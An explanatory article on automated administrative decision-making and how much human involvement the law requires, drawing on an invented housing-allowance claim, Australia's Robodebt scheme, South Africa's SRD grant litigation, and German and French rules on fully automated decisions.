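# Human intervention and procedural rigidity in automated administration: how much control people need to keep

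## What is a human-computer collaborative decision in public administration?

In a human-computer collaborative decision, software prepares or recommends a public authority's decision, and a person takes part before it becomes final. For example, a program proposes refusing a benefit, and a caseworker reads the proposal, checks it against the file and signs it. If the authority issues the refusal without anyone acting on that case, the decision is fully automated.

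Both are administrative decisions, which Roehl's *Automated decision-making and good administration* (2023) defines as legally binding decisions on what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. Examples include grants of benefits, tax assessments, fines and building permits. American lawyers call such a decision an adjudication or order, French lawyers call it an *acte administratif individuel*, and German lawyers call it a *Verwaltungsakt*.

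Public authorities were automating decisions before the current interest in artificial intelligence. Roehl cites a 1991 account of partly automated social security in the United Kingdom, and by 2002 Dutch authorities were handling minor traffic offences and student grants without an official acting on individual cases. Authorities automate to save money, work faster and treat like cases alike. Much of the appeal comes from the number of cases they handle. The US Social Security Administration, for example, handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year (Coglianese, 2021, *Administrative Law in the Automated State*).

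### One claim from application to appeal

In an invented case, Maria rents a flat and applies online for a housing allowance, which the statute grants to tenants whose regular household income is below 1,800 euros a month. Her monthly wage is 1,650 euros, but in March her employer also paid her 900 euros in overdue overtime.

The application form has a field for last month's income and no room for comments, so Maria enters 2,550. A clerk at a counter or on the telephone could hear about the overtime at this point and add a note. A program then compares her entries with the tax and population registers, a step called data matching. An official may handle the mismatches, but Maria's figures match, so nobody looks at them.

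The program then compares 2,550 with 1,800 and returns "not eligible". In some authorities, a second program would also score her file for fraud risk, and a high score would send it to an investigator. The people who most influenced this step did so long before, when they wrote the rule or chose the score that triggers an investigation.

The system uses the result to draft a refusal. A caseworker can then open the payslips, ring Maria and change the draft. Signing is the caseworker's last chance to do so before the refusal binds her, and the record looks the same whether the caseworker signs after forty seconds or an hour. The notice then goes out, ideally with the name of someone Maria can call. If she appeals, another official and later perhaps a judge will review the case. If the authority had automated every step before the appeal, the official handling it would be the first person to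 learn about the overtime.

Roehl notes that, in practice, systems often combine several programs, databases and online portals. Researchers who mapped automation across the New South Wales government for the NSW Ombudsman in 2023 reported that it is not always clear where a system starts and ends. Whether a person took part in a decision therefore depends a good deal on which step one looks at.

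### Degrees of automation and kinds of software

Roehl arranges automation on a continuum. At the low end, software gathers data and displays it to an official. A little further along, it also suggests a decision. Both are decision support, because the official still has to decide. At the far end, the system issues the decision without involving a public servant. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) illustrates the difference between the two ends with a model that classes patients at an overcrowded hospital as eligible or ineligible for emergency care. If the model classes a patient as ineligible, the hospital can deny care automatically, or it can first send the result to a nurse who knows the patient's medical history and may override it.

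Partly automated decisions fall in between, with software completing some steps or some cases alone. An authority might let the program grant allowances by itself and send every proposed refusal to an official. Or it might treat the program's result as a default, which Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe in *Assessing Automated Administration* as standing unless a person overrides it. Defaults are hard to classify. If the caseworker opens Maria's file and lets the refusal stand, a person has taken part, but if nobody opens it before the deadline, the decision is fully automated, regardless of the rules in the office manual.

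The degree of automation is independent of the kind of software. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government systems into five types. In a hand-coded system, programmers write the decision rules themselves ("refuse if monthly income is 1,800 or more"). The benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way. All the other types learn from data:

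- Glass-box systems learn rules that experts can still inspect. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical formula derived from past child welfare records scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect, and an auditor can see which factors push the score up.
- Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, defeat even expert inspection, so auditors have to test their behaviour from outside.
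- General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are black boxes trained for broad use, usually by an outside company, which an authority then adapts.
- Agentic systems build on general-purpose ones and carry out whole series of actions on their own.

For Maria, the difference would be in how well an official could explain a refusal. An official can trace a hand-coded refusal to a line of code and check that line against the statute. If a neural network had produced the refusal, the official could give her only an approximate explanation. But readable rules can still be bad. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could shut out women on maternity leave. Miller wrote *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* as the Ombudsman of New South Wales, the official who investigates complaints against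 the state's agencies. He expects mistakes in translating statutes into code to remain the most common source of unlawful automated decisions.

Lawyers so far seem to care more about how much of a decision is automated than about the type of algorithm. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compared how specialists from different countries would treat the same hypothetical refusal of a benefit. They objected to fully automating the procedure, but specialists from almost every country were untroubled by the type of algorithm.

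### Bound decisions and discretion

In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, a 2024 paper on encoding Spanish administrative rules, gives a simple example. Spanish universities recognise a five-year teaching period after five years of active service, and a program can count the years.

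Discretion is an authority's legal freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case. In one of Conticelli's hypotheticals, a local authority decides whether to grant a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. It considers the needs of the area, the traffic, the population density and the applicant's circumstances, and two sensible officials could reach opposite decisions. Miller explains that when a parliament grants discretion, it has declined to settle the outcome by a fixed rule, and the authority may not impose a rigid rule of its own. Officials must keep their minds "open for the exceptional case", and a program that refused every kiosk below a certain score would leave no room for such cases. Most of the jurisdictions Conticelli compares therefore allow automation only in matters without discretion.

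The distinction is less clear in practice. According to the Spanish paper, most procedures require someone to interpret the rules even where the authority has no discretion, and much of the relevant evidence does not follow directly from the available facts. The decision on Maria's claim is bound, but someone still has to decide whether overdue overtime pay is "regular" income. The programmer who coded income as whatever the tax register showed for the month decided this, probably without noticing.

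### The rights of the affected person

Maria's chances of getting the mistake corrected depend on four procedural rights.

She needs notice from the authority of what it has decided or is about to decide. This is less simple when the decision is a web page. In Conticelli's other hypothetical, which draws on a Dutch case, a restaurant owner applies for pandemic aid through a platform that displays a message of ineligibility, gives no reasons and locks the application. In the Amsterdam dispute over such a refusal, the authority at first denied that it had made a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam held that it had, and only that ruling made an objection and an appeal possible.

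A hearing is a chance to present facts and arguments to the authority, normally before it decides. It need not be elaborate, and a telephone call would be enough for Maria. Administrative lawyers pair hearings with a rule against bias in the decision-maker.

According to Miller, reasons let the affected person understand the decision and let a court or ombudsman check it. With automated decisions, these purposes require different information. Maria needs a couple of plain sentences about her March income, while a reviewing body may need the code and the data. The duty to give reasons also varies by country, and Conticelli notes that the United Kingdom has no absolute duty.

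Finally, in review, another official or a higher authority examines the decision again, and then a court may do so. A Chinese claimant, for instance, could apply to the superior administrative body under the Administrative Reconsideration Law or sue under the Administrative Litigation Law. Some reviewing bodies can decide the whole case again on its merits, while others check only for legal error.

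### Three jobs for a person

People who call for "a human in the loop" may mean quite different jobs. One is deciding each case, as Maria's caseworker does. Only this job makes the original decision collaborative, and it takes the most staff time because someone has to work on every file.

An official can also step in on request, when someone contests a decision that the authority issued automatically. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, relies partly on this approach. This approach costs far less, but it shifts the work to Maria, who must spot the error, realise that she can object and do so in time.

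People can also supervise the system as a whole by testing the program before launch, auditing samples, watching error rates and having the code corrected. A supervisor who discovers the problem with one-off payments can fix it for thousands of claimants who never complained. But Maria's refusal stands until someone reopens it. Supervision alone is therefore not human intervention, which means acting on an individual case with the power to change its outcome. Rystrøm and colleagues expect supervision to matter more as agentic systems spread, because an authority has to monitor and restrain these systems while they run.

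### Why require a person, and why not

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine possible reasons for putting a person into an automated process and criticize policymakers for rarely specifying which they have in mind. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds that no jurisdiction has precisely defined that right. Some of the nine reasons, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with the quality of decisions. In public administration, four considerations matter most.

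The most obvious reason to involve a person in an automated decision is accuracy. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If no answer came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were still wrong. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, although the two sets of cases may not have been alike.

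People can also recognise unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion can correct the estimate. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. However, an official who tailors every decision will stop treating similar cases alike. Crootof and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced AI fails quickly when a task changes slightly. This is now a weaker argument against general-purpose models, which have improved greatly since then, but it is still a good argument against hand-coded rules. Such rules cannot take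 account of what their designers did not foresee, a limitation known as procedural rigidity.

Accountability is a separate matter. Statutory powers belong to a legal person, "a someone" and not "a something" in Miller's phrase, and somebody must answer for their use. The person nearest the machine may take the blame for a system they barely controlled, a risk that Rystrøm and colleagues refer to as "moral crumple zones".

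Another objection is that deciding something important about Maria from her data alone violates her dignity by treating her as an object. This would be true even if the decision were right, so better software doesn't meet the objection. Coglianese, who broadly favours automation, accepts a version of it. He worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and wants people to keep the chance to speak to an official and have their troubles acknowledged.

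Human officials also have failings. Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that people tire, forget, favour evidence for what they already believe and judge differently by race. Some of their examples, such as the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs, are very different from the work of a benefits office, and they do not claim that AI would have prevented them. Their evidence on routine work is more relevant. Results in US disability claims differ markedly between officials, so a claimant's success may depend on who happens to get the file. A single program would treat those claimants alike, and correcting it may be easier than retraining a large staff. Coglianese and Lai conclude that the fair test of a program is whether it works better than the people it would replace.

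They also see no constitutional bar in the United States. Courts there decide how much procedure the government owes by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government, and a program that is more accurate and cheaper does well on the last two. But because a program is consistent, it repeats a mistake in every case the mistake affects. A program that misreads "regular" income refuses everybody with back pay, whereas an official's misreading harms only the claimants that official handles.

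Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the case for replacing officials the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic when the decisions are about people. They are just as sceptical of the "Better Together Argument", which holds that machines will improve human decisions. If they are right, collaboration is not a safe compromise either. A caseworker who simply follows the program's recommendation, which researchers call automation bias, only adds a signature to Maria's refusal.

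## How does automation make administrative procedure rigid?

Procedural rigidity is a procedure's inability to accommodate circumstances its designers did not foresee. It is older than computers, and many clerks have used a paper form as an excuse for being inflexible. But a clerk can also write in the margin, call a colleague or keep the file open until a missing payslip arrives. Automation removes most of these small departures from procedure, at several points between the writing of the rule and the appeal.

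### From caseworkers to system designers

Benefits offices and tax authorities used to be what political scientists call street-level bureaucracies, in which the officials who met the public also made most of the real choices. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how large Dutch agencies moved away from this model. Until the 1980s, a Dutch caseworker often knew the applicant personally, had few detailed rules to follow and faced little outside checking. At first, computers only typed up the caseworker's decisions. Later they supplied standard reasons and then proposed outcomes, so the caseworker mainly entered forms and checked results. In the 1990s the agencies automated form entry too, and after the internet arrived, applicants increasingly filled in the forms themselves.

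In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis gave the name "system-level bureaucracy" to an organisation built around the computer system that does its main work. In 2014 computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases and were deciding about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year. Civil servants handled only the cases the system passed to them, such as cases of suspected fraud or a child born abroad.

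In such an organisation, discretion moves to the people who design the system. They choose which registers to link, which data to use and, according to Zouridis and colleagues, which loopholes in the legislation to tolerate. A minister or senior manager still formally approves every change, but managers mostly monitor how many cases the system processes, and the designers never see an individual case. The programmer who decided what counts as "regular" income in Maria's claim made that decision for every tenant in the country.

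Liu Xing (2022) observes in *行政裁量中的技术控制* ("Technical control in administrative discretion") that Chinese authorities often lack the staff to build their own systems, so they hire companies to do it. He argues that a company that turns legal rules into code is in effect exercising part of the authority's power, which makes hiring one different from buying office equipment.

The translation is also hard to check afterwards. In the two Dutch systems, for child benefit and income tax, the decision rules were almost impossible to trace, although traceability is supposed to be an advantage of hand-coded rules. Programmers had added to the software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

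Some researchers doubt that discretion has moved so completely. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that Dutch officials still had room for interpretation but that the computer system hid it. Officials who type in the facts can, for instance, choose how to describe them, but they lose that choice when applicants enter their own data.

### Forms and hearings

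A form limits which facts can affect a decision. If a statute allows for hardship but the form asks only about income, age and rent, hardship cannot affect the result. Hong (2024), in *Legal Response to The Rigidity of Discretion in Automatic Administrative Punishment*, finds the same problem in China's automated fines, where designers exclude in advance any factor for which the system has no reference value. A comment box helps only if filling it in has some effect, as in German tax returns, where using the free-text field brings in an official. Hong attributes the problem to algorithms, which she says cannot handle ambiguity. That is true of hand-coded rules, but a current language model could interpret Maria's explanation of her overtime if the form let her write one, so using only fixed fields is now more a choice than a technical necessity.

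Automation also weakens hearings, because a program can calculate and issue a decision in a moment, without a natural pause to hear the affected person first. The person then has to challenge a decision that has already been made. This tends to reverse the burden of proof, since the person has to disprove facts that the authority should have established before deciding. Liu notes this problem for Chinese drivers who say that a traffic camera caught someone else's car with a copied number plate.

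Liu thinks individual hearings would cost too much in automated procedures and suggests that the public instead comment on an algorithm before an authority uses it, though he doubts that most people would understand it. Consultation can also only deal with facts that somebody thinks of beforehand, and Maria's employer had not yet paid her overtime when the designers were drawing up the form.

### Discretion as a calculation

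Hong uses the term "rigid discretion" for what happens when designers have to limit or give up discretion to write an algorithm. In Chinese penalty systems, for example, a statute might allow a wide range of fines. The authority then issues a "discretion benchmark", a written guideline that divides the range into bands for typical cases. An officer can still read the guideline with some flexibility, but Liu points out that code removes even this little vagueness.

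China's environment ministry developed a calculator for pollution fines. The officer enters the circumstances of a violation, and the software gives each one a number. Some numbers reflect factors specific to that type of violation, and others reflect factors common to all violations. The software adds up each group and uses the two totals in a formula to calculate a level of seriousness. It converts that level into a sum of money, then adjusts the sum, within set limits, for correction factors. If a relevant circumstance has no number, it has no effect on the fine.

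The police system in Nanjing leaves officers little room to change a penalty, although such systems officially only assist an officer, who reviews the figure and takes responsibility for it. Officers log in and tick the relevant circumstances, and the system produces a penalty. If the proposal is not approved, the officer can submit another one but can no longer change the outcome by changing the ticks. In a case from Zhuhai, a driver named He Youqing challenged a fine, and the traffic police told the court that they could not adjust the amount because they could not alter the settings of the provincial platform. Liu treats this as a plain failure to exercise the discretion that the law gave the police.

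Liu concludes that once designers have paired every fact with a result, a discretionary decision has effectively become a bound one. This conflicts with the ban on replacing discretion with a rigid rule. A guideline that officials never depart from has the same defect, but software can be harder to depart from because an official may need a programmer, not only a reason.

### Data that is hard to correct

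Automated agencies also reuse one another's data. When a Dutch child is born, the municipality registers the birth and sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares the child benefit application for the parents. The bank then sends its decision to another agency, which starts preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. Similarly, the tax authority's income figure goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide who qualifies for their schemes. This saves people a lot of paperwork when the data are right. But a wrong entry at the start produces a series of wrong decisions by agencies that never checked it.

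These agencies rely on the people concerned to report mistakes, but Zouridis and colleagues found that reporting them does not always work. Past decisions were also hard to correct in the systems they describe. An authority can legally withdraw a decision and treat it as if it had never existed, but the software may store that decision as a two-digit code that nobody can delete. Staff can only add a note that the code is wrong.

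An appeal is of little use if the official who hears it consults the same register that was used for the original decision. If the entry is wrong, even a careful official acting in good faith may reach the same wrong answer.

### Robodebt

The best-known case of these mechanisms working together is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its central calculation was a division, and it used no artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

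Under Australian law, benefits depended on recipients' income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The tax office held annual figures from employers. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the two. If they did not match and the recipient gave no better evidence, the program divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights in the period of employment, which could be the whole year, and recalculated the benefit using that average.

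In a simplified hypothetical example, a benefit pays 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 dollars. Ben works from July to December for 2,000 dollars a fortnight, earning 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights. He then loses his job, claims the benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings, so he owes the government nothing.

If the tax record shows only the annual total, averaging gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars for every fortnight of the year. An income of 1,000 dollars would reduce the benefit by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 dollars. Over his 13 fortnights on benefit, Ben appears to have received 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars too much. The agency could add a 10 percent recovery fee, which would bring his debt to 6,435 dollars.

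The same annual total fits quite different histories:

| How Ben earned 26,000 dollars | Real overpayment | Overpayment after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 a fortnight before claiming, then nothing | 0 | 5,850 |
| 1,000 a fortnight all year, none of it reported | 5,850 | 5,850 |
| 2,000 a fortnight while on benefit, none of it reported | 7,150 | 5,850 |

Averaging the annual figure gives the right answer only for the steady earner. It produces a false debt for the honest Ben and too small a debt for the least honest one. Better arithmetic could not fix this, because the annual figure lacks the information the law requires.

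Centrelink's staff used to obtain that information. Before the scheme, they treated a mismatch with the tax data as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers selected the cases that looked most likely to involve an overpayment and contacted the recipient. If the recipient had no payslips, the officers could use the agency's legal powers to get the records from the employer. They sometimes used averaging, but mostly as a last resort.

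Robodebt removed most of this work, and the number of reviews rose from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A letter told recipients to go online and confirm or correct the income on record, sometimes for a job they had left years before. Early letters did not give the compliance team's telephone number. People who did not reply, or who could not find their old payslips, got a debt based on the average. Everyone technically had a chance to correct the figures, but the government had left the job of finding the evidence to the people least able to do it, and rarely used its own power to ask employers.

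The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation, but the following year's Cabinet proposal said no change in the law was needed. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

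Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. From 2017, some tribunal members held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these decisions to a higher court, and it kept averaging in other people's cases. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. When that court approved a settlement for the victims in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people.

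A caseworker with a calculator could have made the error in Ben's case. Automation spread the error to many more cases and removed the telephone call in which Ben would have said that he lost his job in December.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In Australia the program departed from the law. In South Africa, the law itself prescribed the rigid procedure.

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without means. About 8 million people now receive it, at 370 rand (roughly 23 US dollars) a month. Regulations of April 2022 made an online platform the only way to apply. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, according to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The same regulations also lowered the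 income limit from 595 to 350 rand a month, so automation was not the only cause. After a legal challenge, the government raised the limit to 624 rand.

The regulations allowed the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) to test applicants' means with a declaration, a questionnaire and automated checks of government databases and bank accounts. If the bank and database results differed, the bank's result prevailed.

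The bank check added up the month's deposits and compared the total with 624 rand, regardless of what the money was for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money an applicant receives on someone else's behalf. Suppose a woman with no income receives 700 rand from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The check would put her over the limit for that month. Applicants who shared a bank account with relatives had the same problem.

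The databases, which included tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records, also still listed people as working or studying after they had stopped. Both sides in the litigation accepted that the databases were unreliable, but the government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which Twala called absurd.

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal, again online, to an Independent Tribunal whose members the minister appointed. But the regulations barred any evidence that the applicant had not already given to SASSA, and the application form had no place to upload any. The woman with the medicine money therefore could not explain the deposit when she applied or when she appealed. People on the tribunal reviewed the automated decisions, but because they could not consider new facts, they could do little more than repeat the check.

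In the Supreme Court of Appeal, the government's lawyers said that SASSA tells applicants why it refused them so that they can correct the relevant database, and that the tribunal then checks their information against that database (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This might help someone whose tax record is out of date, but it doesn't help someone whose bank correctly recorded a deposit that SASSA misunderstood. Counsel for the applicants said that people lodge a million appeals a month, that 99 percent fail, and that wrongful exclusions through database errors run as high as 33 percent. These are one side's figures, and a high failure rate could mean that most refusals were correct, but a tribunal that consults the same records cannot show whether they were.

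Two civil society organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, had taken the government to court in 2023 with testimony from 79 applicants. The social development department defended bank verification as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing an applicant's means (Daily Maverick, 2026). The National Treasury argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments, and that without the bank check it would in effect go to everyone. It added that widening the appeal procedure could deal with wrongful refusals.

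Twala, the High Court judge, agreed that public money needs safeguards and saw nothing wrong with the questions on the form. However, he held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so one-off payments do not count. Under that interpretation, Maria would have received her housing allowance. In January 2025 he declared both the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional and added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule on applying online. He also deleted the word "not" from the regulation on appeals, which had said that applicants "may not" submit new evidence.

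He also found that the government had kept the checks in order to reduce the number of successful claims and save money. The judgment is therefore less useful as a precedent against rigid procedures in general, because it leaves open how he would have treated an equally crude check adopted in good faith. His remedy was also drastic, even though the applicants had offered a fallback under which SASSA would disregard the bank results only until it had fixed the defects. SASSA might also treat a large deposit as a reason to ask the applicant about it, which would keep much of the protection against fraud.

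Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The department's counsel said that its staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop if the court changed the verification method. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online. On 25 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for judgment. The grant now runs until March 2028, and the government has put its plans for a permanent basic income on hold until the court rules, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The ban on new evidence may be the least controversial part of the case, because the government conceded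 in the High Court that the appeal procedure was too narrow.

The ban also shows that having lawyers check the code against the legislation, a popular remedy, has limits. Such a check would have caught Robodebt, but it would have missed the problem in South Africa, because code that implemented the appeal regulation perfectly would have shut out the same evidence.

### When consistency is worth the rigidity

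Dutch caseworkers once gave female students smaller grants than men because women were supposed to be able to sew their own clothes. Zouridis and colleagues cite this informal office custom as an example of how officials used their discretion before automation. A program that pays every student the statutory amount ends such customs. Zouridis and colleagues worry about who controls system designers, but they accept that automation has made large agencies faster and, in many respects, fairer, because individual caseworkers' prejudices no longer affect who gets a benefit.

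Rigid software also makes favouritism harder. The lock in Nanjing's penalty system inconveniences an honest officer who ticked the wrong circumstance, but it also stops an officer from changing the facts entered until the fine is low enough to suit a friend.

Liu also cites the Taiwanese scholar Chen Min, who argues that the law tells officials to consider all the circumstances of a case, but in practice they consider only the important ones and sometimes forget one of those. A well-designed program includes the same important factors and applies all of them every time. Liu also thinks that people who receive a small fine care less about the exact amount than about whether others pay the same. He cites the police in Bazhong as evidence of success, because their penalty system had reportedly led to no complaints and no reversals on review since early 2016. This is weak evidence, since the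 lack of complaints could mean that people consider the fines fair or that they see no point in arguing with a computer.

The argument from consistency is strongest for simple, frequent decisions that depend in law on a few facts the authority records reliably. A late-filing penalty is a good candidate for automation, if people can still explain that they were in hospital. The argument fails when the recorded facts are not the legally relevant ones. Robodebt was consistent in that it applied one formula to everyone, but the formula worked for people on steady wages and failed for casual workers and anyone who changed jobs, so identical treatment produced unequal results. The South African bank check was consistent in the same sense.

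The harm that a program's mistakes do to people also matters. Liu would allow fully automated discretion only for granting benefits, on the traditional view that benefits, unlike fines, do not interfere with anyone's liberty or property. The South African case makes this line hard to defend, since refusing the grant to someone with no other income can do more harm than a modest fine. It would make more sense to distinguish between favourable and unfavourable outcomes, because Maria may lose the flat if the program wrongly refuses her an allowance, while wrongly granting it only costs the public some money.

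Rigidity can also protect people directly when it fixes the steps of a procedure but leaves the decision open. An overworked official can forget to notify a claimant, or skip a hearing because the answer seems obvious. Software can prevent both by blocking a refusal until the official has sent the notice, waited for the deadline and entered a response to what the claimant said. Liu notes that Chinese traffic enforcement platforms include steps for notice and reasons, although in a reduced form and often too late.

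Such a step protects people only if it brings new information to someone who can act on it. If officials can satisfy the software by ticking "claimant heard", they will soon tick it as a matter of routine. If the housing allowance system had instead blocked every refusal until a caseworker had spoken to the applicant and recorded her answer, Maria could have mentioned her overtime before the decision, even though the form had no room for it.

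## When may an authority decide with no person involved?

Legislatures can limit which decisions software may make alone, but few have done so in a general law. Researchers compared ten countries and the EU in a 2026 issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) reports that most of these jurisdictions neither define an automated administrative decision nor have a general law authorising one. Spain's definition, in a 2015 statute, covers electronic action by a public body in which no civil servant takes a direct part.

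Elsewhere the rules are scattered over sector statutes, judgments and data protection law. A British authority may automate a decision unless a rule prevents it, while a German authority needs a rule that allows full automation. EU data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions, except those that national law authorises.

De Bellis goes further in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, writing that the EU's AI Act makes fully automated decisions unlawful. That seems too strong. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and intervene in them, but this is weaker than requiring an official to act on every case.

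### Germany: a statute and no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An authority has discretion when it can choose the outcome once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of appreciation when the courts largely accept its judgment of whether a condition is met, as they do with examiners who mark a state exam.

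Because full automation requires a legal provision, the legislature, not the authority, decides which procedures suit it, and it has chosen few. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) gives notices for the broadcasting fee and motor vehicle registration as the main practical examples. An older example is the traffic light, which German lawyers classify as a general administrative order even though no official decides when it turns red. The requirement for a legal provision does not apply to software that only prepares or recommends a decision, and German authorities use such software widely.

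Lawmakers also worried that automation would weaken the German principle that an authority must investigate the facts itself, so they added a sentence to section 24 of the same act. An authority that uses automatic equipment must consider any facts a party reports that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would not pick up. For example, if someone writes in to say that the register has the wrong date, the authority must consider this even if the program has no field for it. But the act does not specify how people should report such facts. A person whose form has no comment box has to find another way to reach the authority and know that doing so is worthwhile.

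The legal consequences of ignoring section 35a are mild. Scholars mostly regard an automated decision without a statutory basis as unlawful but valid until someone challenges it. They also class the defect as procedural, and under section 46 a German court will not annul a decision for a procedural error that clearly did not affect the result. A firm that receives a correct refusal from an unauthorised program may therefore lose its case. This approach treats an official's involvement as a safeguard against mistakes. Anyone who thinks human dignity entitles people to a human decision would want the refusal annulled even if it was correct.

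But if the program decided a matter that called for discretion, nobody has exercised that discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that the decision then also has a substantive flaw, which might even make it void.

Section 35a also binds the legislature less than it seems to. It is an ordinary statute, so a later law for a particular sector can depart from it, and its main purpose is to caution lawmakers who draft such laws. Bavaria has already taken a different approach in its Digital Act of 2022, which does not ban automating discretion but requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with contact details that people can easily find. A working telephone number may help someone like Maria more than the theoretical distinction between kinds of power.

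### German tax returns and benefits

Germany's separate procedural codes for taxes and social benefits use a looser test. They allow full automation "provided there is no reason for the individual case" to go to an official. Neither code repeats the ban on automating discretion or requires a further statute before each type of decision can be fully automated. Whether full automation is allowed therefore depends on the individual case rather than the type of case, so an authority needs a way to notice which cases require a person.

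The tax code provides four:

- A taxpayer can write in a free-text field on the return, and an entry there counts as a reason for an official to handle it.
- A risk management program compares returns against criteria that the tax authorities keep secret, and passes unusual ones to an official.
- The program must send a sufficient number of returns, chosen at random, for a full check.
- Officials can pull any return out of the automated process themselves.

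Each of these devices can catch errors that the others miss. The risk program can only find what its designers thought of, while the taxpayer may know something they did not consider, such as why this year's medical costs were so high. Random checks can uncover errors that neither the designers nor the taxpayers have noticed. An official who sees the same odd figure in three returns from the same employer can check the rest of that employer's returns.

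Some cases that need human review will still not get it. Taxpayers who misunderstand the form may not realise that they have anything to explain, and a filter for implausible claims may miss a return that claims too little. Random checks will catch a few of these cases, but they mostly help the authority estimate how many there are.

The social benefits code has the same general test and a similar duty to consider facts that the software misses, but no list of devices. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that this is justified on the grounds that administrative procedures outside tax assessment vary too much for strict rules. That is a reasonable argument against prescribing the same form for every benefit. It is less persuasive against requiring some channel for identifying unusual cases, since a rule that a person must handle those cases does little if nobody can identify them.

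### France: conditions on the algorithm

French law used to forbid fully automated decisions. In 2018 the legislature allowed them, and a group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect, to strike down the change. The senators argued that authorities would give up assessing people individually, and that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite its own rules, so that the authority would not know which rules it had applied.

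The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law on the understanding that an algorithm applies rules and criteria the authority has set in advance. It also listed the conditions. The authority must state in each decision that it is based on an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features to the person concerned. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If the person appeals to the authority, it must decide again without relying on the algorithm alone. The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated that person.

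None of these conditions depends on whether the decision is bound or discretionary, so the resulting division of cases differs from the German one. Under these conditions, a program could by itself refuse a housing allowance based on income, but not a disability allowance based on a medical diagnosis, however precisely the statute defined the disability.

The Council held that an authority may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming a legally protected secret. De Bellis expects French authorities to be able to withhold the source code of programs that detect tax fraud, because disclosure could hamper the investigation of offences. If the secrecy extends to how the program works, the tax office may not base a decision on the program alone. According to Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*,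 French courts will treat a decision as void if the authority does not disclose the decision's algorithmic basis.

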